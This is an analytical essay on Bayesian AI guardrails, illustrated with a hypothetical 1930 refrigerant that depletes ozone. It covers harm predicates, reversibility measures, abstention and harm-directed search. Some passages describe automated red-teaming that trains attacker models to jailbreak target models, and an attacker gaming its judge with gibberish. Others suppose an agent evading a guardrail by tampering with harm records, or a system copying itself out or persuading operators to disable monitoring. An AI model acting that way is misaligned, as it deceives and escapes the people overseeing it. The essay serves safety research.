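For a trained classifier, the second premise is partly an empirical question. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests it directly, using a dataset of prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It compares a classifier trained on the full training set with one trained without any examples on four randomly chosen unsafe topics. The comparison uses F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall both when a classifier misses unsafe prompts and when it flags safe ones.

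| Topic | Trained on the topic | Topic removed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The paper concludes that the classifier learned general signs of unsafe behaviour. That may be right, but the topics left in the training data suggest a simpler explanation. They included another category of misinformation, as well as cyberattacks and hate speech, which have something in common with fraud and violence. They included nothing as similar to copyright. If this difference explains the results, classifiers generalise to harms that resemble the ones they were trained on, which is little help with a new kind of bad outcome. This explanation is only a guess, since it rests on four topics and a single large drop.

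How a model is asked about harm also seems to matter. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activity of language models. The probes had learned superficial patterns and did poorly on data unlike their training data, yet the same language models classified harmful and harmless material very accurately when asked directly. This supports Bengio's preference for stating harm in words, since a question can draw on more of what a model has learned than a classifier fitted to a sample can.

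Evidence from practice is less encouraging. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that two threats most often get past the guardrail deployed by Sangfor, a Chinese security company: harmful topics that never appeared in training, and new jailbreak techniques (wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training). Requests on the new topics read like ordinary ones, so filters that look for suspicious wording let them through. Across many domains, *Poly-Guard* (2025) finds that guardrails have much higher precision than recall. Their alarms are usually right, but the share of unsafe content they miss is larger than the share of their alarms that are false.

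All these tests use text, mostly messages between people and chatbots, whereas the harm predicate of a Bayesian guardrail has to judge predicted outcomes in the world. Every "unseen" topic in the tests is also one that people had already labelled as harmful. Nobody can assemble a test set of harms that nobody recognises, so the results probably make classifiers look better at recognising unanticipated harms than they are.

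### Keeping several interpretations of harm

Any single definition of harm may be too narrow, so the guardrail can keep many and use the most cautious one that is still credible. This extends Bengio's caution about hypotheses to the definition of harm.

Whether this makes a search more likely to find hypothesis 5 depends on how the guardrail combines the interpretations. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to the interpretation that harm means human deaths and 5% to a more cautious one that also includes the destruction of ecosystems. Under hypothesis 5, the cautious interpretation gives a score of nearly 1, while the average over both is about 0.05. If the other scores stay the same, a search directed by the cautious interpretation produces hypothesis 5 about once in 55 draws, while one directed by the average produces it about once in 1,050, which is no better than undirected sampling. The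 2026 design uses the average, so an unusual interpretation raises its estimate of harm only in proportion to that interpretation's probability.

In Bengio's proposal, the interpretations come from human culture. That might have been enough to recognise harm to the reefs even in 1930, because conservationists had long argued that wild nature has value apart from its uses. But probably no interpretation will represent a kind of harm that nobody has ever expressed.

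Cautious interpretations also classify many things as harmful. Article 23 of the Universal Declaration includes protection against unemployment. Household refrigerators put ice sellers out of work, so on one credible reading even the safest refrigerant violates human rights. A guardrail could avoid this by ignoring interpretations below some probability, but a cutoff of 10% would also exclude the ecosystem interpretation.

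### Warning signs

Another approach is to look for features that many catastrophes share, whatever their content. Many can't be undone, and many leave people with fewer options than before. Research on side effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has produced two ways to measure this. Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues in 2019, compares acting with doing nothing:

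penalty = average over states s of max(0, R(s | do nothing) − R(s | act)),

where R is how easily the agent can still reach state s. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed a year later, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals:

penalty = average over goals i of |Q(i | act) − Q(i | do nothing)|,

where Q is how well the agent could achieve goal i afterwards. This penalises gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from gathering power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains the reasoning: an action that has large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too, even if nobody has managed to write the true goal down.

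Unlike a longer list of harms, these measures could in principle detect a new kind of bad outcome. If the reefs die, no action can bring back a world with living reefs, so relative reachability penalises the loss even if no designer ever thought about reefs. But this works only if the description of the world includes reefs. If it records only appliances and people, the penalty for losing the reefs is zero.

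A detailed description brings a different problem, because the measures can then count a harmless permanent change as a loss. Under hypothesis 1 the gas is harmless, but once it has leaked from millions of refrigerators nobody can collect it again, so a world without it is out of reach. Hypothesis 5 also involves a permanent change. To tell the two apart, the guardrail has to give living reefs more weight than an atmosphere free of one inert gas, and such weights amount to a definition of harm. The measures can also miss harms that close off no options, such as months of severe pain that leave no trace.

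Work from 2026 applies the idea to AI agents that act through software tools, for instance by booking a flight or sending a message. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far a tool call can be undone, using annotations of how the tools relate to one another. If another call reverses the first, the score is the weight w attached to that annotation. If another call only compensates for it, the score is

w × (1 − loss).

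With a weight of 1, a booking that the agent can cancel for a 20% fee would score 0.8. A call that irreversibly uses something up, or that has an effect outside the system, scores 0. Since the rules are fixed, the same annotations always produce the same verdict.

The quality of that verdict depends on the annotations. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also classifies tool calls from declared records, without consulting a model at the time of the call, and acknowledges that writing and reviewing the records takes judgement. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, can mark their own tools as destructive or read-only, but that the standard treats these labels as advisory. An annotator labelling the action "ship refrigerators" in 1930 would probably have marked it as reversible, since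 a company can recall its refrigerators.

### Abstaining when the predicate is unsure

A guardrail could also refuse to approve anything that the predicate can't classify with confidence. This works when the uncertainty is visible, for instance when a score is close to 0.5 or when credible interpretations disagree. But an unrecognised harm often produces no such signal. For example, the broad predicate classifies the dying reefs with as much confidence as the harmless gas.

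Yu and colleagues measured a related failure. They removed half the categories from several lists of unsafe content, showed models material already known to be unsafe, and asked whether any remaining category fitted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, commercial models since replaced by newer ones, tended to force the material into one of the remaining categories. Across seven test sets, Gemini's F1 scores for spotting material that belonged to none of the listed categories ranged from 15 to 43, and GPT-4o-mini's from 32 to 57. The researchers' own model, trained on deliberately incomplete lists, scored between 57 and 68. Training can evidently make a model better at noticing that its list is incomplete. But the models in this test did not have to recognise that the material was harmful, which is the harder part when the harm is new.

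Sangfor's system measures unfamiliarity directly, by computing how far a conversation is in meaning from the most similar training examples. It flags conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from each other, and a security team then checks whether the guardrail has missed a category of harm. The system can flag unfamiliar material even when the classifier is confident that the material is safe. Most unfamiliar material is harmless, though, so the method identifies candidates for review and cannot replace the predicate.

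Developers may also discard doubt that people have expressed. In the *Aegis2.0* (2025) dataset, 3,840 of 29,048 examples (13%) had "Needs Caution" as their majority label. The developers trained a permissive model that counted all of these as safe. That choice may suit some applications, but a guardrail meant to abstain when unsure would need those examples as a separate class.

The 2026 design assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option, which is true only if doing nothing is safe. During an epidemic, for example, abstaining on a new vaccine is dangerous too. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstention carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

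### The cost of blocking harmless actions

Extra interpretations, warning signs and abstention all make the guardrail block more actions, and most of the additional blocked actions will be harmless. Suppose that one proposed action in 10,000 leads to an unanticipated catastrophe, and that a warning sign catches nine out of ten of these but also flags 5% of harmless actions. Out of 100,000 actions, the guardrail would then block nine of the ten catastrophic ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the catastrophes are bad enough. But the people who run the system would see more than 500 false alarms for each correct one, and they may raise the threshold or switch the guardrail off.

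In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list controlling overcaution as an open problem. More data will not necessarily solve it, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. In the gambling-machine experiment, the guardrail with a long shortlist stayed strict even when the researchers raised its risk tolerance, because it tended to overestimate risk. The researchers suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent. That should help with routine actions, but not with an action like selling a new gas worldwide, which a mentor could demonstrate only by actually doing it.

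The designer can also adjust the caution as the system runs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does this by building on attainable utility preservation and replacing its fixed penalty strength with a calibrated one, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. A guardrail calibrated this way need not be stricter than its target violation rate requires. However, the calibration requires a way to detect violations, so it does not count harms that go unrecognised.

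### Harm that happened and harm that was recorded

A predicate that learns from records of harm has a further weakness. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses that agree about everything except the meaning of H. On one, H equals 1 when harm has occurred. On the other, H equals 1 when the records show that harm has occurred. While the records are accurate, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so

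P(occurred | D) / P(recorded | D) = P(occurred) / P(recorded).

The ratio stays the same however much data is collected, so no number of accurate records can determine which of the two the guardrail should use.

When the recording fails, the data favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally probable, and then harm occurs but is recorded as not having occurred. If that record had a probability of 1% under the "occurred" hypothesis and 99% under the "recorded" hypothesis, the odds are now 99 to 1 against "occurred", the hypothesis people want the guardrail to use. If the guardrail then restrains an agent only from causing recorded harm, the agent could get around it by tampering with the records.

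The shortlist version of the guardrail offers some protection. If the shortlist is long enough, it very probably contains both hypotheses until the recording first fails. If tampering counts as harm under the "occurred" hypothesis, a guardrail that uses the worst prediction on the list can block the first attempt at tampering. The argument covers only that attempt, because a successful one produces data that count against the "occurred" hypothesis.

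Records can also fail without tampering. In the early 1980s a NASA satellite measured the very low ozone values over Antarctica, but the software flagged them as probable errors, and the British team, using a ground instrument, published first. The records of refrigerant harm available in 1930 described leaks, poisonings and fires, so a predicate trained on them would have been much like the narrow predicate.

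### How the 2026 design defines harm

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the designers specify a harmful event H in natural language rather than defining harm in general. The formal results apply to whatever event the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the right event an important and very difficult normative question, and leave it open. They add that a specification that could withstand a system searching for ways around it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. H does not have to be perfect for the paper's purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system, and the Predictor never learns to pursue or avoid it.

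The paper's examples are outcomes that a system could bring about in many ways. In one, H is the event that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, whether by copying itself to an outside server or by persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. In another, economic, computational or political resources become concentrated in a single actor beyond a stated limit. Defining events this way works well for new causes of known outcomes, because a designer can ask how likely a system is to escape oversight without foreseeing how it might do so.

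Training must also give at least a minimum weight to questions about H, including every question whose answer, if released, could change the probability of H. This ensures that training checks the Predictor's accuracy on the stated harm. It doesn't ensure the same for harms outside H, so the designers' choice of H affects which questions training must cover as well as what the guardrail blocks.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount even with the guardrail in place. The argument for a small bound is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. To let that happen, the Predictor would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If 1% of comparable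 Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

An unrecognised hazard can cause harm without that coordination. The theorem measures errors against the Bayesian posterior, so if the posterior gives the hazard almost no weight, a Predictor can match the posterior exactly and still misjudge all 10,000 turns. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case, since their theorems do not establish whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The refrigerant would fall under that exclusion, and a single mistaken approval would have been enough to put it on sale.

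## Harm-directed search: what it finds and what its silence proves

A harm-directed search gives every hypothesis a weight, which is its posterior probability multiplied by its score from the harm predicate:

w(h) = P(h | D) × P(H = 1 | a, h).

For the refrigerant, the harmless gas has a weight of 0.940 × 0.001 = 0.00094 and the poisonous gas has a weight of 0.040 × 0.9 = 0.036. The poisonous gas is less than 1/23 as probable as the harmless one, but its weight is 38 times as large, so the search examines it first.

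A guardrail can maximise, by searching for the hypothesis with the largest weight, or sample hypotheses in proportion to their weights. Either way, it then checks how likely harm is if the hypothesis it found is true, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a limit C. With C at 10%, a guardrail that maximises would find the poisonous-gas hypothesis, which gives a 90% chance of harm, and reject the refrigerant, whereas one that averages over the posterior would put the risk at about 5% and approve it.

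Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low temperature as a quick way to find a cautious hypothesis. The sampler raises each weight to a power above 1 before it draws, so it favors heavy hypotheses more strongly. This finds the most prominent danger faster but the others more slowly. With the broad predicate, a sampler that squares the weights gives 87% of its draws to poisoning and produces hypothesis 4, the damage to the ozone layer, about once in 145 draws, compared with about once in 17 without squaring.

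### Two bounds on the real risk

Proposition 3.3 in the 2024 paper justifies the maximising rule. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single source, that the hypotheses can be put in a list (possibly an infinite one), and that no two of them predict the same distribution of observations. The true hypothesis h\* must be on the list with a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, the guardrail eventually has enough data that any hypothesis h′ with the greatest weight satisfies

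P(H = 1 | a, h\*) ≤ P(H = 1 | a, h′).

The real risk is no higher than the heaviest hypothesis predicts. This is because, under these assumptions, the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, another hypothesis can equal or exceed its weight only by predicting at least as much harm.

The proposition does not specify how much data is enough, and for the refrigerant no amount of laboratory data would be, because such data cannot distinguish hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 4. This violates the assumption that hypotheses predict different observations. Suppose hypothesis 4 is true but has a posterior of 0.001 instead of 0.004. Under the broad predicate its weight is 0.0008, slightly less than that of the harmless gas. Once tests have eliminated poisoning and fire, the maximising guardrail picks the harmless gas, puts the risk at 0.1%, and approves a product whose real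 risk is 80%.

Proposition 4.5 needs neither independent observations nor distinct hypotheses. It uses the shortlist, where α sets how much posterior a hypothesis needs to stay on the list. If α < δ × P(h\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H = 1 | a, h\*) ≤ the largest P(H = 1 | a, h) for any h on the shortlist,

at every moment and for every action. The true hypothesis must still be in the set with a prior above zero.

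This works because data rarely provide strong evidence against the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability of the true hypothesis's posterior ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. A shortlist of all hypotheses at or above that level therefore keeps the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

The shortlist is limited in size because each new member has to add at least a fraction α to the total. If the top hypothesis has a posterior of 0.94 and α is 0.0002, the list has at most 310 members. According to the paper, approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

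The weights also give a much weaker bound that needs no independent data. It is the largest weight divided by δ × P(h\*). If hypothesis 4 is true, with a prior P(h\*) of 0.004 and a failure tolerance δ of 5%, the bound is 0.036 / 0.0002 = 180. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound doesn't restrict the probability of harm.

Both propositions fail if the true hypothesis is missing from the set. In the paper's example, a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands tails 60% of the time. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. If only one of them predicted harm, a guardrail could approve an action, reject it after more data, and approve it again after still more.

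### The refrigerant, draw by draw

The probability that a sampler produces a given hypothesis is the hypothesis's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Under the narrow predicate, that sum is 0.0504. Hypothesis 4 has a weight of 0.004 × 0.001 = 0.000004, so it appears about once in 12,600 draws. The table gives the average number of draws before each hypothesis first appears.

| Hypothesis | Sampling from the posterior | Steered by the narrow predicate | Steered by the broad predicate |
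|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless | 1.1 | 54 | 57 |
| 2. Poisons people | 25 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3. Catches fire | 67 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 4. Destroys the ultraviolet shield | 250 | 12,600 | 17 |
| 5. Kills reefs but no people | 1,000 | 50,400 | 53,600 |

A computer could check all five hypotheses here, but a realistic space has too many to check, so the search has to stop early. If it stops after 100 draws, the chance that it has produced hypothesis 4 at least once is 33% when it samples from the posterior, 0.8% when the narrow predicate steers it, and 99.8% when the broad predicate does.

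Suppose the company's tests then rule out poisoning and fire completely. The remaining posteriors sum to 0.945, so each grows slightly, and hypothesis 4 rises from 0.0040 to 0.0042. Under the narrow predicate, every remaining hypothesis scores 0.001, so the guardrail approves the refrigerant whichever rule it uses.

Under the broad predicate, the outcome depends on the decision rule. Hypothesis 4 now has the greatest weight, 0.0034 compared with 0.0010 for the harmless gas. A guardrail that maximises selects hypothesis 4, which gives an 80% chance of harm, and rejects the refrigerant. The shortlist rule also rejects the refrigerant, provided α is below about 0.0042. A guardrail that averages puts the risk at 0.44% and approves the refrigerant, even with a limit as strict as 1%. A guardrail can therefore find the dangerous hypothesis and recognise the harm, but still approve the refrigerant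 if its decision rule dilutes the result.

The tests also change what the narrow search generates. Once every remaining hypothesis has the same score, the predicate no longer affects which hypotheses are drawn, and the sampler goes back to drawing from the posterior. Hypothesis 4 now turns up about once in 236 draws, compared with once in 12,600 before the tests. The guardrail therefore generates the right hypothesis fairly often but passes over it every time, though a chemist reading through the draws might notice it.

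### What the gambling machine measured

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a gambling-machine problem small enough to work out exactly. They ran 10,000 games for each setting, and each game lasted up to 25 pulls. The payouts were noisy, and the payout level that set off an explosion was roughly what the best arm was expected to pay on average. The game ended if a guardrail rejected every arm.

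For comparison, one guardrail had the unfair advantage of using the true hypothesis. With a low limit on risk, the agent hardly ever died, but with a limit of 10% per pull it died often. Over 25 pulls, a 10% risk on each gives a 93% chance of an explosion (1 − 0.9²⁵). A limit that seems cautious for one action can therefore be too loose for a long series, and none of the bounds adds up risk over a series.

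The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 rejected most actions, as the shortlist guardrail did with a small α, so the agent seldom died and earned little. The proposition's assumptions did not hold here, because the agent chose its pulls based on earlier payouts and some hypotheses predicted identical data. When the shortlist guardrail had a 10% limit and a high α, extra risk began to reduce the agent's reward, because early explosions ended games in which it would have earned more.

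The researchers also tested how often the shortlist's worst prediction was at least as high as the real risk. For the larger values of α, this happened considerably more often than the theory guarantees. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. It did well overall because of the safer arms, where an overestimate matters least. This is consistent with the theory, which would guarantee 95% reliability only for α below about 0.00005 in a problem with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses.

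The computer could check every hypothesis, and harm was defined as a number above a threshold. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by being cautious when the search is complete, but provides no evidence about coverage.

### What an empty search proves

In a larger space a search may find nothing because there is nothing to find or because it missed something. How reassuring an empty result is depends on the probability d that the search would have found a dangerous hypothesis if there was one. If q was the probability, before the search, that one existed, then after an empty search it is

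q × (1 − d) / (1 − q × d).

Suppose q is 10%. If the search would have found the hypothesis 95% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability to about 0.55%. If it would have found it 2% of the time, the probability falls only to 9.8%, so the operators have learned almost nothing, although the empty result looks the same on the screen in both cases.

The figure q is the probability that the space contains a credible hypothesis of serious harm. The probability that the harm will happen is usually much lower. In the refrigerant example, such a hypothesis certainly exists under the broad predicate, although it is probably false.

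People who search for lost ships and aircraft have used the same calculation for decades. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. In 2010 oceanographers removed drift paths they considered outliers and drew a rectangle that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the wreck. A sonar search of the rectangle found nothing.

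French investigators then asked a team of search analysts to start again from all the evidence. As Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain, the team represented the possible locations by 75,000 points. For each failed search, they multiplied the probability of every point by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and then rescaled the total to 1:

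new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − chance of detection).

The estimated probability that the wreck lay in a given place fell sharply if earlier teams had searched there well, fell less if they had searched there badly, and rose if they had never searched there. Searchers using a map of these probabilities found the wreck within a week.

One of the failed searches listened for the beacons attached to the flight recorders. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a comment published with the paper, notes that this search appears to have passed over the crash site without detecting anything. If the analysts had ruled out that area because somebody had already searched it, they would not have found the wreck.

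A guardrail's search is just as uneven. Suppose the 10% consists of a 6% chance of a hypothesis involving poisoning or fire and a 4% chance of one of a kind the predicate barely covers, ignoring the chance of both. Suppose also that the search detects the first kind 99% of the time and the second kind 1% of the time. After an empty search, the total chance falls to 4.3%, nearly all of it from the second kind. Running the same search again lowers it only to 4.2%, even if the second run's misses are independent of the first's.

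The runs will often not be independent. If each run had an independent 2% chance of finding the hypothesis, 100 runs would find it 87% of the time. But if the network has a missing mode, every run misses the hypothesis for the same reason, and 100 empty results are little more informative than one.

To detect a danger, the guardrail must be able to represent the hypothesis, generate it, and flag the outcome as harm. If the chances of these are 90%, 50% and 20%, each given success at the previous step, then d, the chance of detection, is their product, 9%. A search that finds nothing then lowers a 10% suspicion to 9.2%. Raising the second chance to 100% with more computing power would lower the suspicion only to 8.4%, because the harm predicate would still miss four out of five of the dangers the search generated.

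Bengio also suggests using the samples to compute a confidence interval for the probability of harm. If none of 1,000 hypotheses drawn from the sampler predicts harm, the usual approximation gives 95% confidence that hypotheses predicting harm make up less than 0.3% of what the sampler produces. The interval accounts for chance variation in the samples, but not for any difference between the sampler's distribution and the true posterior.

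More computing power can reduce that difference. But even a mathematical proof that no hypothesis exceeds the threshold would cover only hypotheses that can be stated in the language and outcomes the predicate flags.

### Variety within a fixed score

Even with a fixed harm predicate, a harm-directed search can find many different dangers or keep returning to one. The best experimental evidence on this comes from automated red-teaming, in which one language model, the attacker, learns to write prompts that get harmful responses from another. A classifier that scores the responses serves as the harm predicate.

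Developers can train the attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the score, or as a generative flow network, which samples prompts in proportion to a reward based on the score. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They measured variety by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distance between all pairs. The attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote nearly the same prompt every time. It succeeded 98% of the time against the model it had trained on, but failed every time against nine of ten other models.

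With proportional sampling alone, the flow network succeeded only 12% of the time in the same test. Few prompts earned a high reward against models with safety training. The researchers therefore collected the successful prompts it had found during training and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all equally. This version succeeded 85% of the time against the original model and between 23% and 77% against the other ten. Its success against unfamiliar models suggests that the prompts differed in more than wording.

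That work is now two years old, and flow networks have since become easier to train. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace much of the trouble to Z, the sum of all rewards, which the older method has to estimate during training. Their method compares prompts in pairs, which makes Z unnecessary. If the sampler produces every prompt x with probability R(x)/Z, then for any two prompts

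P(x₁) / P(x₂) = R(x₁) / R(x₂),

and training can push the two ratios together. The method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because those differences are mostly noise.

Kwon and colleagues measured variety by grouping successful prompts with similar meanings and counting the groups. Out of 1,024 prompts, the new sampler's successes formed 134 groups on average, compared with 18 for the older flow network and 3 for a standard maximiser. All three methods succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the extra variety barely reduced the success rate.

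The size of the gain depends on how one counts. The new sampler found about seven times as many groups as the older one under the main grouping method, and four and a half times as many under another. A rival attacker succeeded with only 79 prompts, but 78 of them fell into separate groups. It looks more varied than the new sampler if one measures the share of results that differ, but less varied if one counts the kinds of weakness found, which is closer to coverage.

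Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on counting groups. They trained the target model to refuse the prompts that one sampler had found, then attacked it with the other sampler's prompts. The model complied with 23% of the new sampler's prompts after training on the older sampler's, but with only 0.03% of the older sampler's prompts after training on the new one's. The new sampler had evidently covered most of what the older one found, and more.

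In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied the two-stage method of Lee and colleagues to newer but small models. The method lowered the average similarity between prompts from 0.62 to 0.54 and raised the success rate from 8% to 79%, compared with an attacker that had only learned from examples. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two stages, and the researchers still consider the prompts too similar.

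They also replaced the classifier. In English, an attacker trained with Meta's Llama Guard succeeded less often than one trained with Qwen3Guard but wrote more varied prompts, while in Turkish the results were reversed. The success and variety of a harm-directed search therefore depend partly on the classifier. Lee and colleagues list this dependence among their limitations, and they used the same classifier to reward the attacker and to judge whether it had succeeded.

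A faulty judge can also mislead the search. The classifier used by Kwon and colleagues gave scores of around 0.2 to 0.3 to meaningless text, more or less at random. Without a filter against gibberish, the attackers learned to produce it to get those scores, and neither the old nor the new training method found any successful attacks. The filter solved the problem because the researchers knew that gibberish was worthless. A filter for hypotheses would be harder to design, because a strange idea may be nonsense or may identify a real danger, such as ozone depletion.

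These results suggest that a harm-directed search need not converge on one danger. However, it finds variety only among things that score well on the predicate steering it. With the broad predicate, a sampler could return many separate routes to mass death, including some that nobody had listed. With the narrow predicate, it could return a hundred distinct groups of leaks and fires, in bedrooms, warehouses and ships, and still return nothing about the stratosphere.

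The comparison with red-teaming also overstates what the guardrail could do. An attacker can send each prompt to the target model, so it learns from real responses even if the judge is imperfect. A guardrail in 1930 could not have released the gas to test hypothesis 4, so it would have had to rely on its own estimates of how plausible the hypothesis was and how many people would die.

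## Diversity-seeking exploration: different in what respect

A harm-directed search returns only what its predicate scores highly, however varied the results are. Diversity-seeking exploration rewards difference instead, so someone has to choose which features make two hypotheses count as different. These features make up the descriptor, and what the exploration can find depends heavily on them.

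### Random draws, novelty, and the best of each kind

The simplest way to explore is to draw hypotheses at random. This needs no descriptor, but it ignores earlier draws, so later draws are no better targeted than the first. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that in most cases the chance of finding the best solution at random falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

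Novelty search replaces chance with a preference for whatever is new. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, breed candidate solutions over many generations, but they choose the parents by how unusual their behaviour is and ignore how well they perform. The usual measure is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours found so far:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, nᵢ),

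where n₁ to nₖ are those nearest neighbours.

In one test, neural networks steered simulated robots through a maze. The ordinary method bred from the robots that finished closest to the goal, and they got stuck in dead ends near it. Novelty search bred from robots that finished where few others had, and it reached the goal in significantly fewer trials. On harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while the ordinary method almost always failed. Simulated two-legged robots bred for novelty also walked further than those bred for walking distance.

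Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when the score leads the search away from the solution. Their example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when people pull and loosens when they push their fingers further in. Hypothesis 4, the damage to the ozone layer, is deceptive. To reach it from what chemists knew in 1930, a search has to pass through "the gas stays in the air for decades", "it drifts up to the stratosphere" and "sunlight frees its chlorine". None of these kills anyone, so a search that builds on its highest-scoring ideas would drop all three, even with the broad predicate. Novelty search would keep them because they are new. The earlier figure of one draw in 17 for hypothesis 4 under the broad predicate assumed a perfectly trained sampler, which would already have overcome this problem.

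The maze result depends on a good descriptor, though. The descriptor recorded a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished, and a robot can't keep finishing in new places without exploring the maze. If it had recorded the direction a robot faced at the end, the robots could have produced every possible behaviour without leaving the first corridor. Lehman and Stanley say novelty search is no panacea, and Mouret and Clune note that it works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large.

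Quality-diversity search asks for difference and quality together. In Mouret and Clune's version, MAP-Elites, the user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, and divides the features into a grid. A designer of robots might choose speed as the performance and height and weight as the features. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, and place each in the cell that matches its features.
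2. If several land in one cell, keep only the best performer.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its own features if that cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 3 until time runs out.

For a guardrail, performance could be posterior probability, so that each cell ends up with the most plausible hypothesis of its kind. A small change to "the gas poisons people" gives "the gas poisons corals", which is much less plausible but survives because it belongs in a different cell. Changing a hypothesis from one cell can thus produce a hypothesis for another, and Mouret and Clune report evidence that this works better than searching for each cell separately.

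Their paper was a draft, and they described its data as preliminary. The method caught on anyway, and its main drawback soon became clear. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, observe that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations. They propose to reduce the number by exploiting how much the best solutions from different cells tend to have in common. It is unknown whether dangerous hypotheses are similar in this way, since poisoning and ozone loss, for example, don't obviously come about by similar means.

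### Recovering the modes a sampler has lost

Research on generative flow networks uses exploration for a different purpose. The designer already knows what the network should produce and wants to find where it falls short. This requires no descriptor, because any object's reward is easy to compute and the designer can compare it with the network's probability of producing that object.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, do this with two networks. Bengio is one of the authors. The Student is the sampler that people want to use, and the Teacher's job is to generate objects on which the Student errs. For an object x that can be built in only one way, the error is

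δ(x) = log R(x) − log(Z × P(x)),

where R(x) is the reward, P(x) is the Student's probability of producing x, and Z is its estimate of the sum of all rewards. A positive δ means that the Student produces x too rarely. Leaving out a small constant, the Teacher's own reward is

R_T(x) = c × δ(x)² × R(x)^α,

where c is 20 if the Student produces x too rarely and 1 if it doesn't. The last factor, with a positive α, keeps the Teacher from wasting effort on objects of little value.

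In each round, the Student, the Teacher or a store of earlier objects supplies a batch. The algorithm calculates each object's reward and the Student's error on it, then adjusts the Student to reduce those errors and the Teacher to produce objects on which they are large. As the Student improves in one region, the Teacher's reward there falls, so the Teacher starts producing objects from other regions.

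Suppose the Student gives hypothesis 4 a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.004, and gives poisoning 0.03 instead of 0.04. If Z is right, δ² is about 231 for the first error and 0.083 for the second. With α at 0.5, the Teacher's reward for hypothesis 4 is nearly 900 times its reward for poisoning, although poisoning is ten times as probable. But nobody can measure the error on hypothesis 4 until one of the networks has produced that hypothesis. Before that, the Teacher can only extrapolate from errors on similar objects. Kim and colleagues count this extrapolation as the Teacher's advantage over replaying past mistakes, which works only if the search has already visited the lost mode.

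The tests used grids where low rewards surround the best regions and a mediocre region between them can draw the search away. On the largest grid, with four dimensions and 32 positions along each, a Student trained only on its own samples found 16.6 of the best points on average. The strongest rival method found 120.4, and adding the Teacher raised the Student's number to 246.6. The reward formula implies that the grid has 1,296 such points, so the best method found 19% of them. These points form 16 separate clusters of 81, and 247 points could come from as few as four clusters, so the Teacher's fifteenfold increase in points found may include a much smaller increase in the number of different kinds.

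Several groups have since tried other ways to push a sampler toward what it misses. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, train networks one after another. They freeze the first and estimate how much reward it already accounts for at each object. The second network then trains on the remainder,

R(x) − R̂(x),

where R̂(x) is that estimate. On a target made of two rings, the first network learned the inner ring and the second learned the outer one. The error fell from 0.0017 to 0.00026. On a target with eight peaks it fell only from 0.0018 to 0.0016.

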